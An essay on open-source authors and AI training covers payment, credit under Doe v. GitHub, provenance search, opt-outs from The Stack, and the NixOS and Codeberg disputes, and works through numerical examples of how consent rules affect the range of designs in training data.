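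Unions in other fields have negotiated terms for the use of AI. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), the Writers Guild of America secured a 2023 agreement that studios could not use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA negotiated consent and payment for digital replicas. These unions bargain with employers that need their members to keep working, whereas open-source authors mostly have no common employer and have already licensed their code for anyone to use.

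Bargaining would therefore cover mainly future work, and authors would have to withhold that work from companies that refused to pay, which conflicts with publishing it for everyone. Vincent and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an organisation shares material freely with everyone except the market leaders. Such terms would protect small developers and open projects, but they wouldn't count as an open-source licence, which must let anyone use the code. Competition law is another obstacle, because regulators might treat authors who set terms together as a cartel.

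Payment alone would do little for most individuals. If AI companies divided $1 billion among developers according to each one's share of the tokens in The Stack v3's training set, the developer of the 5,000-token settings library would receive about one dollar.

Payment can also change the market in an unwelcome way. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, built an economic model of a platform that sells both creators' work and AI-generated work. Two creators, one with lower-quality work than the other, supply the training data. Each receives a share α of the revenue from their own sales and stays only if that covers their costs:

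α × own sales ≥ costs.

The platform needs their data, so it prices their work low enough for both to keep selling. If it must also share AI revenue equally between them, the condition becomes

α × (own sales + ½ × AI revenue) ≥ costs.

Suppose a creator's share of revenue, α, is 0.3 and their costs are 3. Without payment for data, the creator needs sales of 10 to cover those costs. With payment, if AI revenue is 20 and half is credited to the creator, they receive 0.3 × 10 = 3 and can stay on the platform without selling anything. In the model, the platform then raises the price of creators' work, and buyers switch from the lower-quality creator to AI. Both creators earn more than they would without payment, but consumers are worse off.

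The model fits stock photographs better than open-source libraries, which are usually free. A similar change could still affect authors who earn their income from hosting or support. If they were paid for their data, they might keep writing code, but users might stop dealing with them directly and receive their ideas only through an AI model's defaults. Authors who want pluralism would therefore need to bargain over how companies tune and share their AI models, as well as over money.

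### Publicly funded models

Tan and colleagues propose that governments, universities and non-profit organisations should fund and run AI systems. They want public money to pay for post-training and for running the models, because an open model is of little use to people who can't afford to operate it. Sweden already has a public language model, GPT-SW3, meant to work well in Swedish and other Nordic languages. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, was trained on a French public supercomputer.

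A public developer could choose goals that companies have little reason to pursue. It could test whether the membership programs a model writes accept people with only one name, or reward a model for offering several working designs.

Critics reply that public technology projects are often slow and that powerful interests can capture them. Tan and colleagues acknowledge the risk but cite GPS and the physics laboratory CERN as successes. Public ownership can also concentrate control, since a government that runs the only affordable model decides what that model writes. Tan and colleagues list close state control of private companies, as in China, among existing approaches to public AI, but it gives programmers no obvious say. Several public developers, each accountable to different people, would come closer to the ten independent owners in the thought experiment.

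## Whether authors must be credited

Authors who get neither money from AI companies nor a say in their decisions might still settle for credit. Most open-source authors already ask for it. *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026), a federal appeals court's opinion on AI coding tools, describes attribution as one of the most common conditions in open-source licences. This condition requires anyone who shares the code, or something derived from it, to include the licence with the author's name and copyright notice.

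A model that leaves out this information can reduce pluralism even if its code is varied. Suppose someone asks for a settings reader and happens to get one built by combining small functions. If the model also named the library from the opening example, this person could read the author's explanation, see how the style works on harder files and look for similar projects. Without the name, the code looks like the model's own invention, and the person has no way to find the tradition behind it.

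Authors may also lose a reason to publish, since a notice tells users whom to thank, hire or ask for help.

### Tunney's complaint

Tunney, who found that Claude could not say what code she had written, relies on that kind of recognition. In 2018, after six years of saving money at Google, she left her job to write open-source software. She uses the permissive ISC licence, under which authors give up most of their power to charge, and says she gets respect in return. People see her name at the top of each file and remember that she helped them, which makes it easier for her to earn a living.

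When a programmer asked Claude about her code in 2024, it took her for a political activist. She had attended a protest on Wall Street 13 years earlier, but she had also put her name on thousands of public source files.

Tunney suspects that AI companies treat authors' names as personal information and remove them with programs such as Microsoft's Presidio, but she offers no evidence of what Anthropic did. Her suspicion is plausible for some models, since Hugging Face replaces names in The Stack v3 with placeholders. But a model could also be trained on thousands of files with a person's name at the top and still fail to answer a question about that person, because the files contain code and little about who wrote what. A 2024 model's answer to one question is also weak evidence about current models.

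Tunney also says the ISC licence requires Claude to know and remember that she helped it. The licence requires the copyright notice to appear in all copies of the software. It doesn't require people who read the code to remember its author, so her claim holds only if the model, or what it writes, counts as a copy.

### Doe v. GitHub

A group of anonymous programmers raised a similar objection when they sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex, two tools that write code. Their complaint gave examples of Copilot reproducing their code "essentially verbatim" but without their names, copyright notices or licence terms, and alleged that such copying increases as models grow. Research supports this last claim in general. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that larger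 models memorise more of their training data. Models reproduce some memorised text only if the prompt contains enough of the text that surrounded it in the training data.

The programmers relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 American law. It forbids intentionally removing or altering "copyright management information", such as an author's name or licence terms, without permission. It also forbids distributing copies of a work while knowing that this information was removed or altered without permission.

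On 16 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled for the companies. It accepted that the programmers had standing (the right to bring the case) because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury. But Judge Miller, who wrote the opinion, concluded that Copilot creates new works that never contained the information, so it does not "remove or alter" information from a copy of an existing work. On this reasoning, photocopying a page and cutting off the author's name may break this part of the law, but writing out a similar page from memory does not.

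The ruling does not protect all AI-written code. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), an article by a technology trade group that supported the companies in court, notes that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice. Copying code can also be ordinary copyright infringement, which the programmers' remaining claims did not allege.

The programmers had a second theory, about the inputs to training, but the court refused to consider it. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, they had not given enough notice of it. The ruling therefore leaves open whether a company breaks the law if it strips licence headers from code before training.

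The case isn't over either. Venable's *DMCA Question Certified for Appellate Court in Action Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that in September 2024 the district court sent only the DMCA question to the appeals court, before the rest of the case was finished. Two claims for breach of contract were not part of the appeal and remain before the district court. They may suit the programmers' complaint better, because a licence that requires users to keep a notice goes further than a law against removing notices. The programmers would still have to show that the licence terms cover what Copilot does.

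The day after the ruling, Anthropic cited it in a dispute about song lyrics with music publishers who had brought a similar DMCA claim, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). The judge had not decided that claim when PayAuthors reported the filing.

### A win for programmers or a loss

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, welcomed the decision. In *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) called it a big win for internet users and programmers because it stopped a narrow rule from becoming a new source of liability. EFF and Public Knowledge (2025) had filed a brief in the appeal, and EFF held that the DMCA did not create a general right to attribution.

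The way section 1202 works helps explain EFF's concern, and why a loss for these programmers could still be a win for programmers in general. Bersh (2026), in the *Stanford Law Review*, points out that a person who sues under it need not show that copyright protects the material, and that the defendant cannot rely on fair use. The law also allows at least $2,500 in damages for each violation. If a court treated every similar program without a notice as a violation, a tool that wrote a million of them could owe $2.5 billion. A hobbyist whose program for reading settings resembled someone else's might also face a claim. Large companies could afford lawyers and insurance, but small developers of open-weight models often could not, so a broad rule might leave users with fewer models.

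The programmers can fairly reply that, in their examples, Copilot returned nearly the same code they had written, not loops that happened to resemble theirs. They had let anyone use the code on condition that their notice stayed with it, and Copilot left the notice out. It makes no practical difference to the author whether a person deleted the name or a model never produced it. The user is also worse off, because someone who wants to obey the licence can't do so without knowing it exists.

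Two proposals fall between these positions. Bersh would have courts apply section 1202 to language models only when the output is identical to an existing work. Authors Alliance (2025), a group that also filed a brief, would apply it to unlawful exact copies and large excerpts, but not to new adaptations. Both proposals would protect the hobbyist. But Bersh's test would be easy to avoid, because a tool could change one variable name in each program it writes. Including large excerpts would deal with some of these cases, but a court would then have to decide how much of a small library counts as a large excerpt.

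### Copying a passage and learning a technique

A company could comply with all these rules and still treat authors badly. Programmers' habits offer a moral standard. They expect anyone who pastes a function from another project to keep its notice, but they don't expect this of someone who reads the settings library and then writes a recipe reader in the same way. Few programmers could list the people whose code taught them the basics.

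By that standard, authors have a strong claim to credit when a model reproduces a recognisable passage of their code, but a weak one when it uses their technique. This is a problem for pluralism because unusual authors mainly contribute techniques. Models tend to memorise passages that their training data repeats, so a rule that credited only copied passages would mostly credit people whose code is already widespread, and seldom someone who wrote a little-known library.

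Tunney asks readers to imagine that calculus textbooks had survived but Isaac Newton's name had not. The comparison is good, but it supports a narrower duty than she may intend. A history of calculus should name Newton, but an engineer who uses calculus to design a bridge doesn't need to. Likewise, a model could write most programs without naming anyone, as long as it answered accurately when a user asked where an approach came from. This would address much of Tunney's complaint, since she mostly wants Claude to know who helped it.

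A model differs from a human learner in important ways, however. People who learn from open-source code often give something back by reporting faults, recommending the library or publishing work of their own. They also remember some of their teachers. Tunney doubts that she would have taken up programming without role models such as Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. A model can learn from millions of repositories and then answer questions from people who would otherwise have visited them. The company that trains it can also keep complete records of its sources, so it can't use a person's excuse that nobody remembers where they learned everything.

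These differences give AI companies duties that individual programmers don't have. But they don't justify a notice on every program, since a list of thousands of people who once wrote a similar loop would help nobody. It would be more useful for companies to keep records of the code they train on and let people search them.

### How a search for sources works

Gurioli and colleagues built a search system of this kind. It takes a fragment of code and looks for the files that the fragment most likely came from, in five steps:

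1. A small model converts every piece of code in the training set into a list of 1,024 numbers. The researchers trained it to give a fragment and its source similar lists, and to keep unrelated pieces apart.
2. The system converts the new fragment in the same way and retrieves the 100 pieces of code with the closest lists.
3. It reduces the fragment and each of the 100 candidates to a set of fingerprints. To do this, it removes comments and spaces, turns every overlapping sequence of five characters into a number, and keeps the lowest of every four neighbouring numbers.
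4. It ranks the candidates by the similarity of their fingerprints to the fragment's, using the same formula J that The Stack uses to find duplicates.
5. It shows the user the ranked list, which can include each source's author and licence if the dataset records them.

The third step uses Winnowing, an older method that teachers have long used to catch students who copy each other's programs. Any run of eight characters that survives in both programs gives them at least one fingerprint in common, so changing a few names does not hide the copying. But Winnowing alone takes about 1,000 times as long to search a billion files as a million. The search by lists of numbers should take only about one and a half times as long, because its time grows with the logarithm of the number of files.

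The researchers tested the system on 100,000 pieces of code from The Stack v2. They cut out fragments of different lengths and replaced some of the names in half of them. A search scored 1 if the true source came first in the results, ½ if it came second, ⅓ if it came third, and so on, or 0 if it was missing. If two searches ranked the source first, one ranked it second and one missed it, the average score would be 0.625, or 62.5 per cent.

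| Length of fragment | Average number of lines | Winnowing alone | Combined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 1.5 | 20.4% | 10.5% |
| 15 tokens | 2.2 | 46.0% | 35.0% |
| 30 tokens | 3.7 | 68.3% | 68.9% |
| 60 tokens | 6.5 | 84.2% | 89.6% |
| 120 tokens | 11.4 | 91.3% | 95.4% |
| 480 tokens | 30.6 | 97.8% | 99.3% |

The system is therefore good at tracing a whole function to its source but poor at tracing a line or two, which many programs may share anyway. It also handles renaming much better than OLMoTrace, an existing tool that searches for exact runs of text. OLMoTrace scored 44.3 per cent on 60-token fragments with some names replaced.

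Real use would be harder than this test. The full corpus of The Stack v3 has the contents of 15.6 billion files, about 156,000 times as many pieces of code as the researchers searched. A larger collection contains more misleading near-matches. Every fragment in the test came from a file in the collection, so there was always a right answer. Code that a model writes may have no single source, which is why Gurioli and colleagues left out heavily edited copies and programs that do the same job in different ways.

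A match between generated code and an existing file doesn't prove that the model learned from that file, because two programmers can write the same function independently. An interface should therefore label its results "similar code" and let the user judge whether the model copied it. Some commercial tools give unreliable sources. An earlier study cited by Gurioli and colleagues found that up to 48 per cent of the links Gemini gave as sources for its code were unrelated to that code.

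The search also needs access to the training data. The Stack v2 suits it because each file has a permanent identifier that leads to its repository, its history and so its authors. If a company doesn't disclose its model's training data, nobody outside the company can run the search. The summaries that European law requires don't help, because they don't contain the data to be searched. Gurioli and colleagues want companies to release their training data, or at least an index that people can query. An index would let a company keep its dataset private and still let the settings library's author check whether the library was in it.

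Credit is much easier to give when a coding agent reads a repository during its task. The agent's software can record which files it opened, so it could list those projects and their licences beside the finished code without searching any training data. The list might include projects the agent read but did not use, but it would be short and would name real projects.

### Credit for groups and traditions

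No search of this kind would find the source of a technique, and it isn't obvious what counts as the source. One test would credit an author if the model would have written something different without that author's work. But as with the measure of influence described earlier, ten authors who share a technique could each get no credit. The test would also deny Newton the credit he deserves for calculus, because Gottfried Leibniz developed it independently and mathematicians would have had it without Newton.

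It may be fairer to credit the ten authors as a group. Programmers already accept this for large projects. The copyright notice for the programming language Go names "The Go Authors", and Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser, has a similar notice.

A model could also credit a tradition. For example, programmers use the term "parser combinators" for small functions that combine to read text. If a model wrote a settings reader this way, it could add a one-line comment that names the technique and mentions Parsec, a well-known Haskell library. This would probably be more accurate than crediting one author, since models seem to learn techniques from many documents. The model wouldn't need to search its training data, and the user would have a term to look up or use in a later request.

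The same kind of comment could help someone who gets the usual loop. Nobody needs credit for the loop, but the comment could mention parser combinators as an alternative the user might prefer. The volunteer at the swimming club doesn't read code, so the model would have to mention the alternative in its reply and explain what difference the choice would make to the club.

Group credit has its own biases. Naming Parsec draws more attention to a project that is already famous, just as models already favour popular libraries. Other traditions have no agreed name that a model could use to credit them. For example, programmers in a country where many people have only one name may share good ways of storing members' records, but have no term for their approach. A model may also name the wrong tradition, and a beginner would be unlikely to notice.

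It would also do little for Tunney, because a user who learns that a style comes from Haskell programmers doesn't learn who any of them are. The comment could instead link to a community-maintained list of projects that includes small libraries as well as famous ones. Whoever wrote the settings library could add it to the list, and a user who followed the link would find the author's name at the top of each file.

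## Whether publishing code is consent to training

Credit would not satisfy authors who never wanted companies to train models on their code. Whether their complaint is fair depends on what they agreed to when they published the code. They may have given companies legal permission to train on it. They may have consented to training, meaning they knew or expected it might happen and accepted it. Or they may endorse training, as Sanfilippo does, and want models to learn from their work.

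An author can legally permit a use of their code without expecting it or approving of it. The programmer who wrote the settings library chose the MIT licence in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and could have expected companies to train on the code, but may still dislike their doing so. Someone who published a similar library under the same licence in 2010 can't have had language models in mind.

Surveys suggest that most people want companies to ask permission first. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked 76 AI researchers and developers and 212 members of the public whether companies should be free to train on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Among the public, 90 per cent were against and 4 per cent in favour, compared with 64 per cent and 31 per cent among the researchers and developers. However, the respondents were mostly European volunteers,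 and the question wasn't about open-source code, whose authors have already given the public some permission.

Programmers who use open licences may mind less if AI models train on their code. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) describes interviews and workshops with 50 people, mainly from North America and Europe. Most felt neutral or positive about models learning from their permissively licensed work, and none of those interviewed wanted to withdraw it. But BigCode found these people through a research institute and events about open data, where support for sharing is probably above average.

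### What an open licence permits

The case for treating publication as consent has three steps.

1. The MIT licence lets anyone "deal in the Software without restriction", provided they keep its notice.
2. Training a model on the code is one way of using it.
3. People who allow every use also allow the uses they didn't think of.

Researchers who build datasets often rely on similar reasoning. *Long Code Arena* (2024), a set of tests for code models, collected code from GitHub without notifying the developers or asking for their consent. It used only permissively licensed code, which the paper said ensured that the code could be reused.

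The third step is the most controversial, but open source partly depends on it. If every new kind of use required new consent, nobody could build on a library without tracking down its author. In *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a thread on the forum of the Linux-based operating system NixOS, one contributor recalls an old rule among free-software advocates. Before publishing code, authors should imagine their worst enemy using it in the way they would like least, and choose another licence if they can't accept that.

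Critics reply that nobody can consent to something they had no reason to expect. In *Opt-out form*, a discussion on Hugging Face's website, a commenter points out that the permissive Apache 2.0 licence is about 20 years old and predates modern AI. The commenter contrasts this with informed consent in research, where participants must know the likely consequences of taking part. *What Makes Code Generation Ethically Sourced?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 32 people who use, build or study code models, including six who had asked to leave The Stack. Three of those six wanted model developers to get authors' agreement before using their code. One respondent thought this should apply even to MIT-licensed code, because authors had released it before language models became common.

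Open-source companies have faced unforeseen uses before. When cloud companies began selling access to databases that others had written, the database company MongoDB adopted a licence that restricts this for new versions. Older versions kept their old licence, so MongoDB accepted that its earlier permission still held, even for a use it disliked. A new licence would not help an author who objects to training if the law lets companies train on code without one.

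An open licence shows that an author accepted unexpected uses in general. That is some evidence of consent to training, but it is weak for code published before about 2021, when few programmers expected their code to be used to train AI. The argument doesn't cover the unlicensed code in The Stack v3.

### The dispute at NixOS

The NixOS thread began when a contributor found that The Stack v3 included all the project's repositories and asked someone with enough authority to withdraw them. Another contributor asked why anyone who objected would work on an MIT-licensed project. The objector answered that the licence requires its notice to stay with the code. The Stack records each file's repository and detected licences, but the objector argued that users of the dataset still have to find the notices themselves, and that the notices are then lost in training.

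If the objector is right, companies can't rely on the licence as consent, because the author agreed to reuse only on a condition that the companies ignore. But the condition applies to copies and "substantial portions" of the software, which clearly covers the dataset and may not cover a model that reproduces nobody's text. The Ninth Circuit's ruling in Doe v. GitHub didn't settle whether it does, since the ruling concerned a different law.

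Hughes and colleagues write that BigCode kept only code under licences without an attribution clause, because nobody could guarantee that a model would credit its sources. Yet BigCode's dataset, The Stack, includes code under the MIT licence, which requires attribution, and under its terms, users must follow attribution clauses where relevant.

Copyleft authors have a similar complaint, because a company that trains a closed model on their code gives them nothing in return. The Stack leaves out copyleft code, but authors can't check whether closed laboratories do the same.

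The objector also couldn't withdraw the code alone. The Stack accepts a removal request only from a repository's owner, in this case the NixOS organisation. The person who offered to put the question on the agenda of the organisation's Steering Committee disagreed with the objector, and encouraged companies to train on contributions that person had made so that models would get better at Nix, the project's programming language. The committee's decisions can be slow. One member explains in *Steering Committee Report* (2026) that most decisions need four of seven votes, and that the voting system deliberately gives seats to opposing groups.

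Any decision would override somebody's wishes. If NixOS stayed, companies could train on the objector's work, and if it left, contributors who wanted better models would lose their chance to help. Removing only the objector's lines would leave broken files, since contributors edit each other's work. *From Software Heritage to CodeCommons* (Di Cosmo, 2026) lists determining who owns a source file among the difficulties in reusing code. The choice also matters more for a small language such as Nix than for Python.

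### Opting out of The Stack

An author who wants to remove code from The Stack enters a GitHub username into a tool called Am I in The Stack, which lists the repositories included under that name. The author then files a request on GitHub to remove some or all of them, and BigCode checks that the request comes from the owner. BigCode's *Datasets* says that the next version will exclude the code and that a stored record of the request will keep it out of later ones. For version 3, Hugging Face removes withdrawn repositories before each patch release. The terms of use require people who have downloaded the dataset to update to the newest version.

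Few developers opted out at first. *SantaCoder* (2023), a paper on BigCode's first model, reports nine opt-out requests by the end of October 2022, covering 299 repositories. BigCode had already left 161 of these out of The Stack because they lacked a permissive licence, and it removed the other 138. By the time it prepared the data for its next model, StarCoder, 44 people had opted out. For StarCoder2, Lozhkov and colleagues removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations. This removed 22,066 files, or about one in 30,000 in the training set.

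BigCode's second opt-out repository later received 1,664 requests, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / bigcode-project issue stats*, though one person can file several. There seems to be no published count of how many BigCode has honoured since StarCoder2. The commenter who raised informed consent wrote that even the earliest requests appeared to have had no effect. A developer using the name arborelia complained on Hugging Face's site that the checking tool showed their code had been removed from version 2.1, but Hugging Face was still distributing version 2.0.1, which BigCode had used to train StarCoder2 (arborelia, in *Legal issue(s)*).

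Removing code from a dataset doesn't change models that developers have already trained on it. The models don't store each repository in a separate set of parameters, and Hughes and colleagues call removing specific information from them an open technical challenge. BigCode could retrain StarCoder2 without arborelia's code, but that would require a full training run and probably change the model very little.

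Copies of code can also remain in the dataset after the original is removed. As *StarCoder* (2023) acknowledges, anyone may copy openly licensed code into another repository, and the opt-out covers only the repositories named in the request. If The Stack has kept a popular project's copy of the settings library, a request from the library's author won't remove it.

When developers don't disclose their training data, as Di Cosmo notes, authors have no way to remove their work at all.

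### What the law says about training

If training is fair use, it doesn't require the author's permission, but American courts haven't settled whether it is. In June 2025 a federal trial judge in California held in Bartz v. Anthropic that training on books was fair use and called it "quintessentially transformative". One NixOS contributor quoted that ruling, and another wrongly believed that the Supreme Court had decided the question. According to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), a second California judge also found fair use the same month but warned that such copying would often be illegal. In September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so the question remains open for models that write code.

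If training is fair use, a company doesn't need the author's licence to train on the code and can disregard the licence's conditions while doing so. But the company's permission then comes from the law, so it isn't evidence that the author agreed.

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (analysis by computer) unless the rightholder has expressly reserved that use. For online material, the reservation should be machine-readable. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) argues that this rule supports opting out of AI training.

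Few websites have used the technical signals for opting out of training. In a 2023 crawl, Common Crawl, which collects web pages for researchers and companies, found one of these signals in only 115 of 19.7 million records. That signal was sent in a page's headers, and on GitHub the company controls those, not its users. Di Cosmo's slides mention a proposal for automatic opt-outs for source code. A signal stored in the repository itself would stay with the code when it is copied. Until authors have a well-known way to refuse, the lack of an opt-out is poor evidence of consent, though it may satisfy the law.

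### Codeberg's two votes

Some programmers have tried to decide these questions together. Codeberg, a German non-profit association that hosts open-source projects as an alternative to GitHub, put two motions about AI to its members in July 2026. *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* (Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl, 2026) reports that both passed.

In the first motion, Codeberg promises not to use its users' code or data to train generative AI, and calls the technology incompatible with responsibly creating and maintaining free software. But the promise binds only Codeberg, so companies may still train on the public code. Anyone can download it, and Greshake Tzovaras and colleagues write that Codeberg is happy to provide this access.

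The more controversial motion bans "vibe-coded" projects, which the new terms define as those that "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI, according to OMG! Ubuntu (2026). Members approved it by 358 votes to 144, with 14 abstentions. That is 71 per cent in favour, excluding abstentions, but turnout was about half, so only around a third of active members voted for it.

Codeberg's reasons are partly financial. AI companies' crawlers load every page and every old version of each file, which slows the site for everyone. Codeberg also blames AI for the rising price of hardware, including a type of storage drive that has gone from €700 to €3,700 within a few years. It objects to spending donations on AI-written projects with one developer and almost no users, some of which use more resources than its largest community projects.

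Codeberg's other reasons concern collaboration. It argues that people who can generate a program for their own needs have less reason to improve a shared one, and that maintainers waste time on poor AI-written contributions. It adds that programmers now suspect each other of using AI, and that people can use models for "license laundering", generating code from a copyleft project without taking on its duty to share.

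Codeberg plans to enforce the ban gently. Established projects that accept some AI-written code are unlikely to be affected, and Codeberg will probably tolerate small personal tools. It might therefore allow the swimming club's program, a newcomer's project that could widen the range of published code, although the association discourages such projects.

SourceHut (2026) also restricted AI-written projects in August, but its staff made the final decision after consulting the community.

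### When refusals narrow the range

Suppose 1,000 people each publish a program for managing memberships. Of these programs, 900 keep everyone's records in one central database. The other 100, from a community that cares strongly about privacy, keep each member's details on that member's own device. If 5 per cent of the people who wrote central designs refuse to let their code be used for training, and 60 per cent of those who wrote private designs do, 855 central programs and 40 private ones remain. The private designs' share falls from 10 per cent to 4.5 per cent.

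In general,

new odds = old odds × (share of private authors who stay) / (share of central authors who stay).

Here the odds fall from 100/900 (about 0.111) to 0.111 × 0.40/0.95 (about 0.047). Refusals distort the balance only when communities that write code differently also refuse at different rates.

Nobody seems to have measured how often people who withdraw their code from training also design programs differently from those who don't. Hughes and colleagues list the reasons people gave for leaving The Stack, including a preference for opt-in, the lack of payment, fear of legal liability, personal information in the code and a belief that the code was too poor to train on. None of these has much to do with how a person designs programs. A connection is more plausible in communities like Codeberg's, whose members chose a non-commercial host and may design software with similar values in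 mind. But individual requests have removed so little from The Stack that they can hardly have changed the range of code in it. The Stack also excludes all copyleft code, partly on a guess about what its developers wanted, and this has probably had a much larger effect.

If the company in the example ignored all the refusals, the private designs would keep their 10 per cent share. But the company would be using the work of 105 people against their wishes, including 60 of the 100 whose designs made the collection more varied. Doing this for the sake of pluralism would be strange, because the company would be valuing a community's designs while dismissing its members' views about their own work.

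The refusals do disadvantage other people, since a swimming club that would prefer the private design is less likely to hear of it. The 60 authors also can't reasonably demand that no model ever learn the technique, because no one owns a technique. But they are asking only that companies not train on their code, and a company can usually learn the technique from someone willing.

The company could, for instance, count each of the 40 remaining private programs 2.375 times, making them equivalent to 95 and restoring their share to 10 per cent. But repetition can't bring back ideas that appeared only in the missing programs. If each private author independently has a 60 per cent chance of refusing, an idea that only one of them used has a 60 per cent chance of disappearing, and an idea that five of them used has a chance of 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. To recover a lost idea, the company could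 pay a willing programmer to write new examples.

If companies ignore refusals, people might also publish less code. *AI and the Destruction of the Creative Commons* (Wisniewski, 2026) argues that companies which train without regard for licences have broken a social contract and left authors with every incentive not to share. A respondent to Xu and colleagues likewise expected more projects to close their source. When a company honours a refusal, people can still read the code and use its ideas in their own programs, but if the author hides the code, nobody else can. So far, there is no sign of authors hiding their code on a large scale.

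### Asking, paying and voting

The rule for collecting consent can affect the result as much as people's opinions do. The table applies different rules to the same 1,000 authors, assuming that only one in five fills in a form, whether to refuse or to agree. Payment changes the minds of 30 of the 45 central authors who would refuse, but only 10 of the 60 private ones. In the last row, each community holds a vote that binds all its members.

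| Rule | Central designs | Private designs | Share that is private |
|---|---|---|---|
| No right to refuse | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Opt-out | 891 | 88 | 9.0% |
| Every author asked and answers | 855 | 40 | 4.5% |
| Opt-in | 171 | 8 | 4.5% |
| Every author asked and offered payment | 885 | 50 | 5.3% |
| Majority vote in each community | 900 | 0 | 0% |

Opt-out preserves most of the range, but largely because 84 of the 105 people who object never fill in the form. Companies have an interest in such a rule. heise online's *Only with opt-out* reports GitHub's announcement that from April 2026 it would train on users' interactions with Copilot unless they objected, but would exempt customers on business plans.

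Opt-in uses nobody's code against their wishes, but it leaves out the code of 716 people who would have agreed. With only eight private programs left, a model may not learn that design at all, even though the design's share is the same as when everyone answers. A smaller training set can also make a model less accurate. When Xu and colleagues asked how much accuracy people would give up for an ethically sourced model, the most common answer was up to 10 per cent, and 15.6 per cent of respondents would give up none.

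Selecting training data by legal status, which is less restrictive than requiring authors to opt in, can still produce competent models. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on Common Corpus, about two trillion tokens of uncopyrighted or permissively licensed material, and found that the models performed about as well as others of their size. But the researchers didn't ask each author for permission, so the result doesn't show how a model trained only on opted-in code would perform.

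Payment helps satisfy authors who object to companies profiting from their unpaid work. It does less for those who object to the technology itself, and most individuals would probably receive very little. Loakman and Lin suggest that people might agree to training more readily if the resulting model were free to use. That would suit Hong, who wants openness in return for training, and it could persuade people whom a small payment would not.

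A vote can give a community bargaining power and spare its members from filling in separate forms, but it magnifies differences between groups. In the example, a 60 per cent majority removes every private design, including those of the 40 authors who were willing, while the 45 central authors who object are outvoted, so their objections have no effect. Decisions by large organisations can outweigh individual ones in practice too. Of the 80 million withdrawn artworks in Open Future's report, individuals had withdrawn about 40,000, and platforms and large rightholders nearly all the rest. A fairer arrangement would let a community set the default for its projects but allow members to depart from it where they are the sole author.

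For new code, a hosting site could ask every author to choose yes or no to training when they create a repository, with neither answer selected in advance. This would exclude the code of people who object without losing the code of people who are willing, though projects with many contributors would still need to decide collectively. Companies could then pay for new examples of the approaches that refusals had made rare. Consent is harder to get for older code, because many of its authors have moved on or died and will never answer. A well-publicised opt-out that also covered copies would be a reasonable compromise for that code, but companies shouldn't describe those authors' silence as consent.
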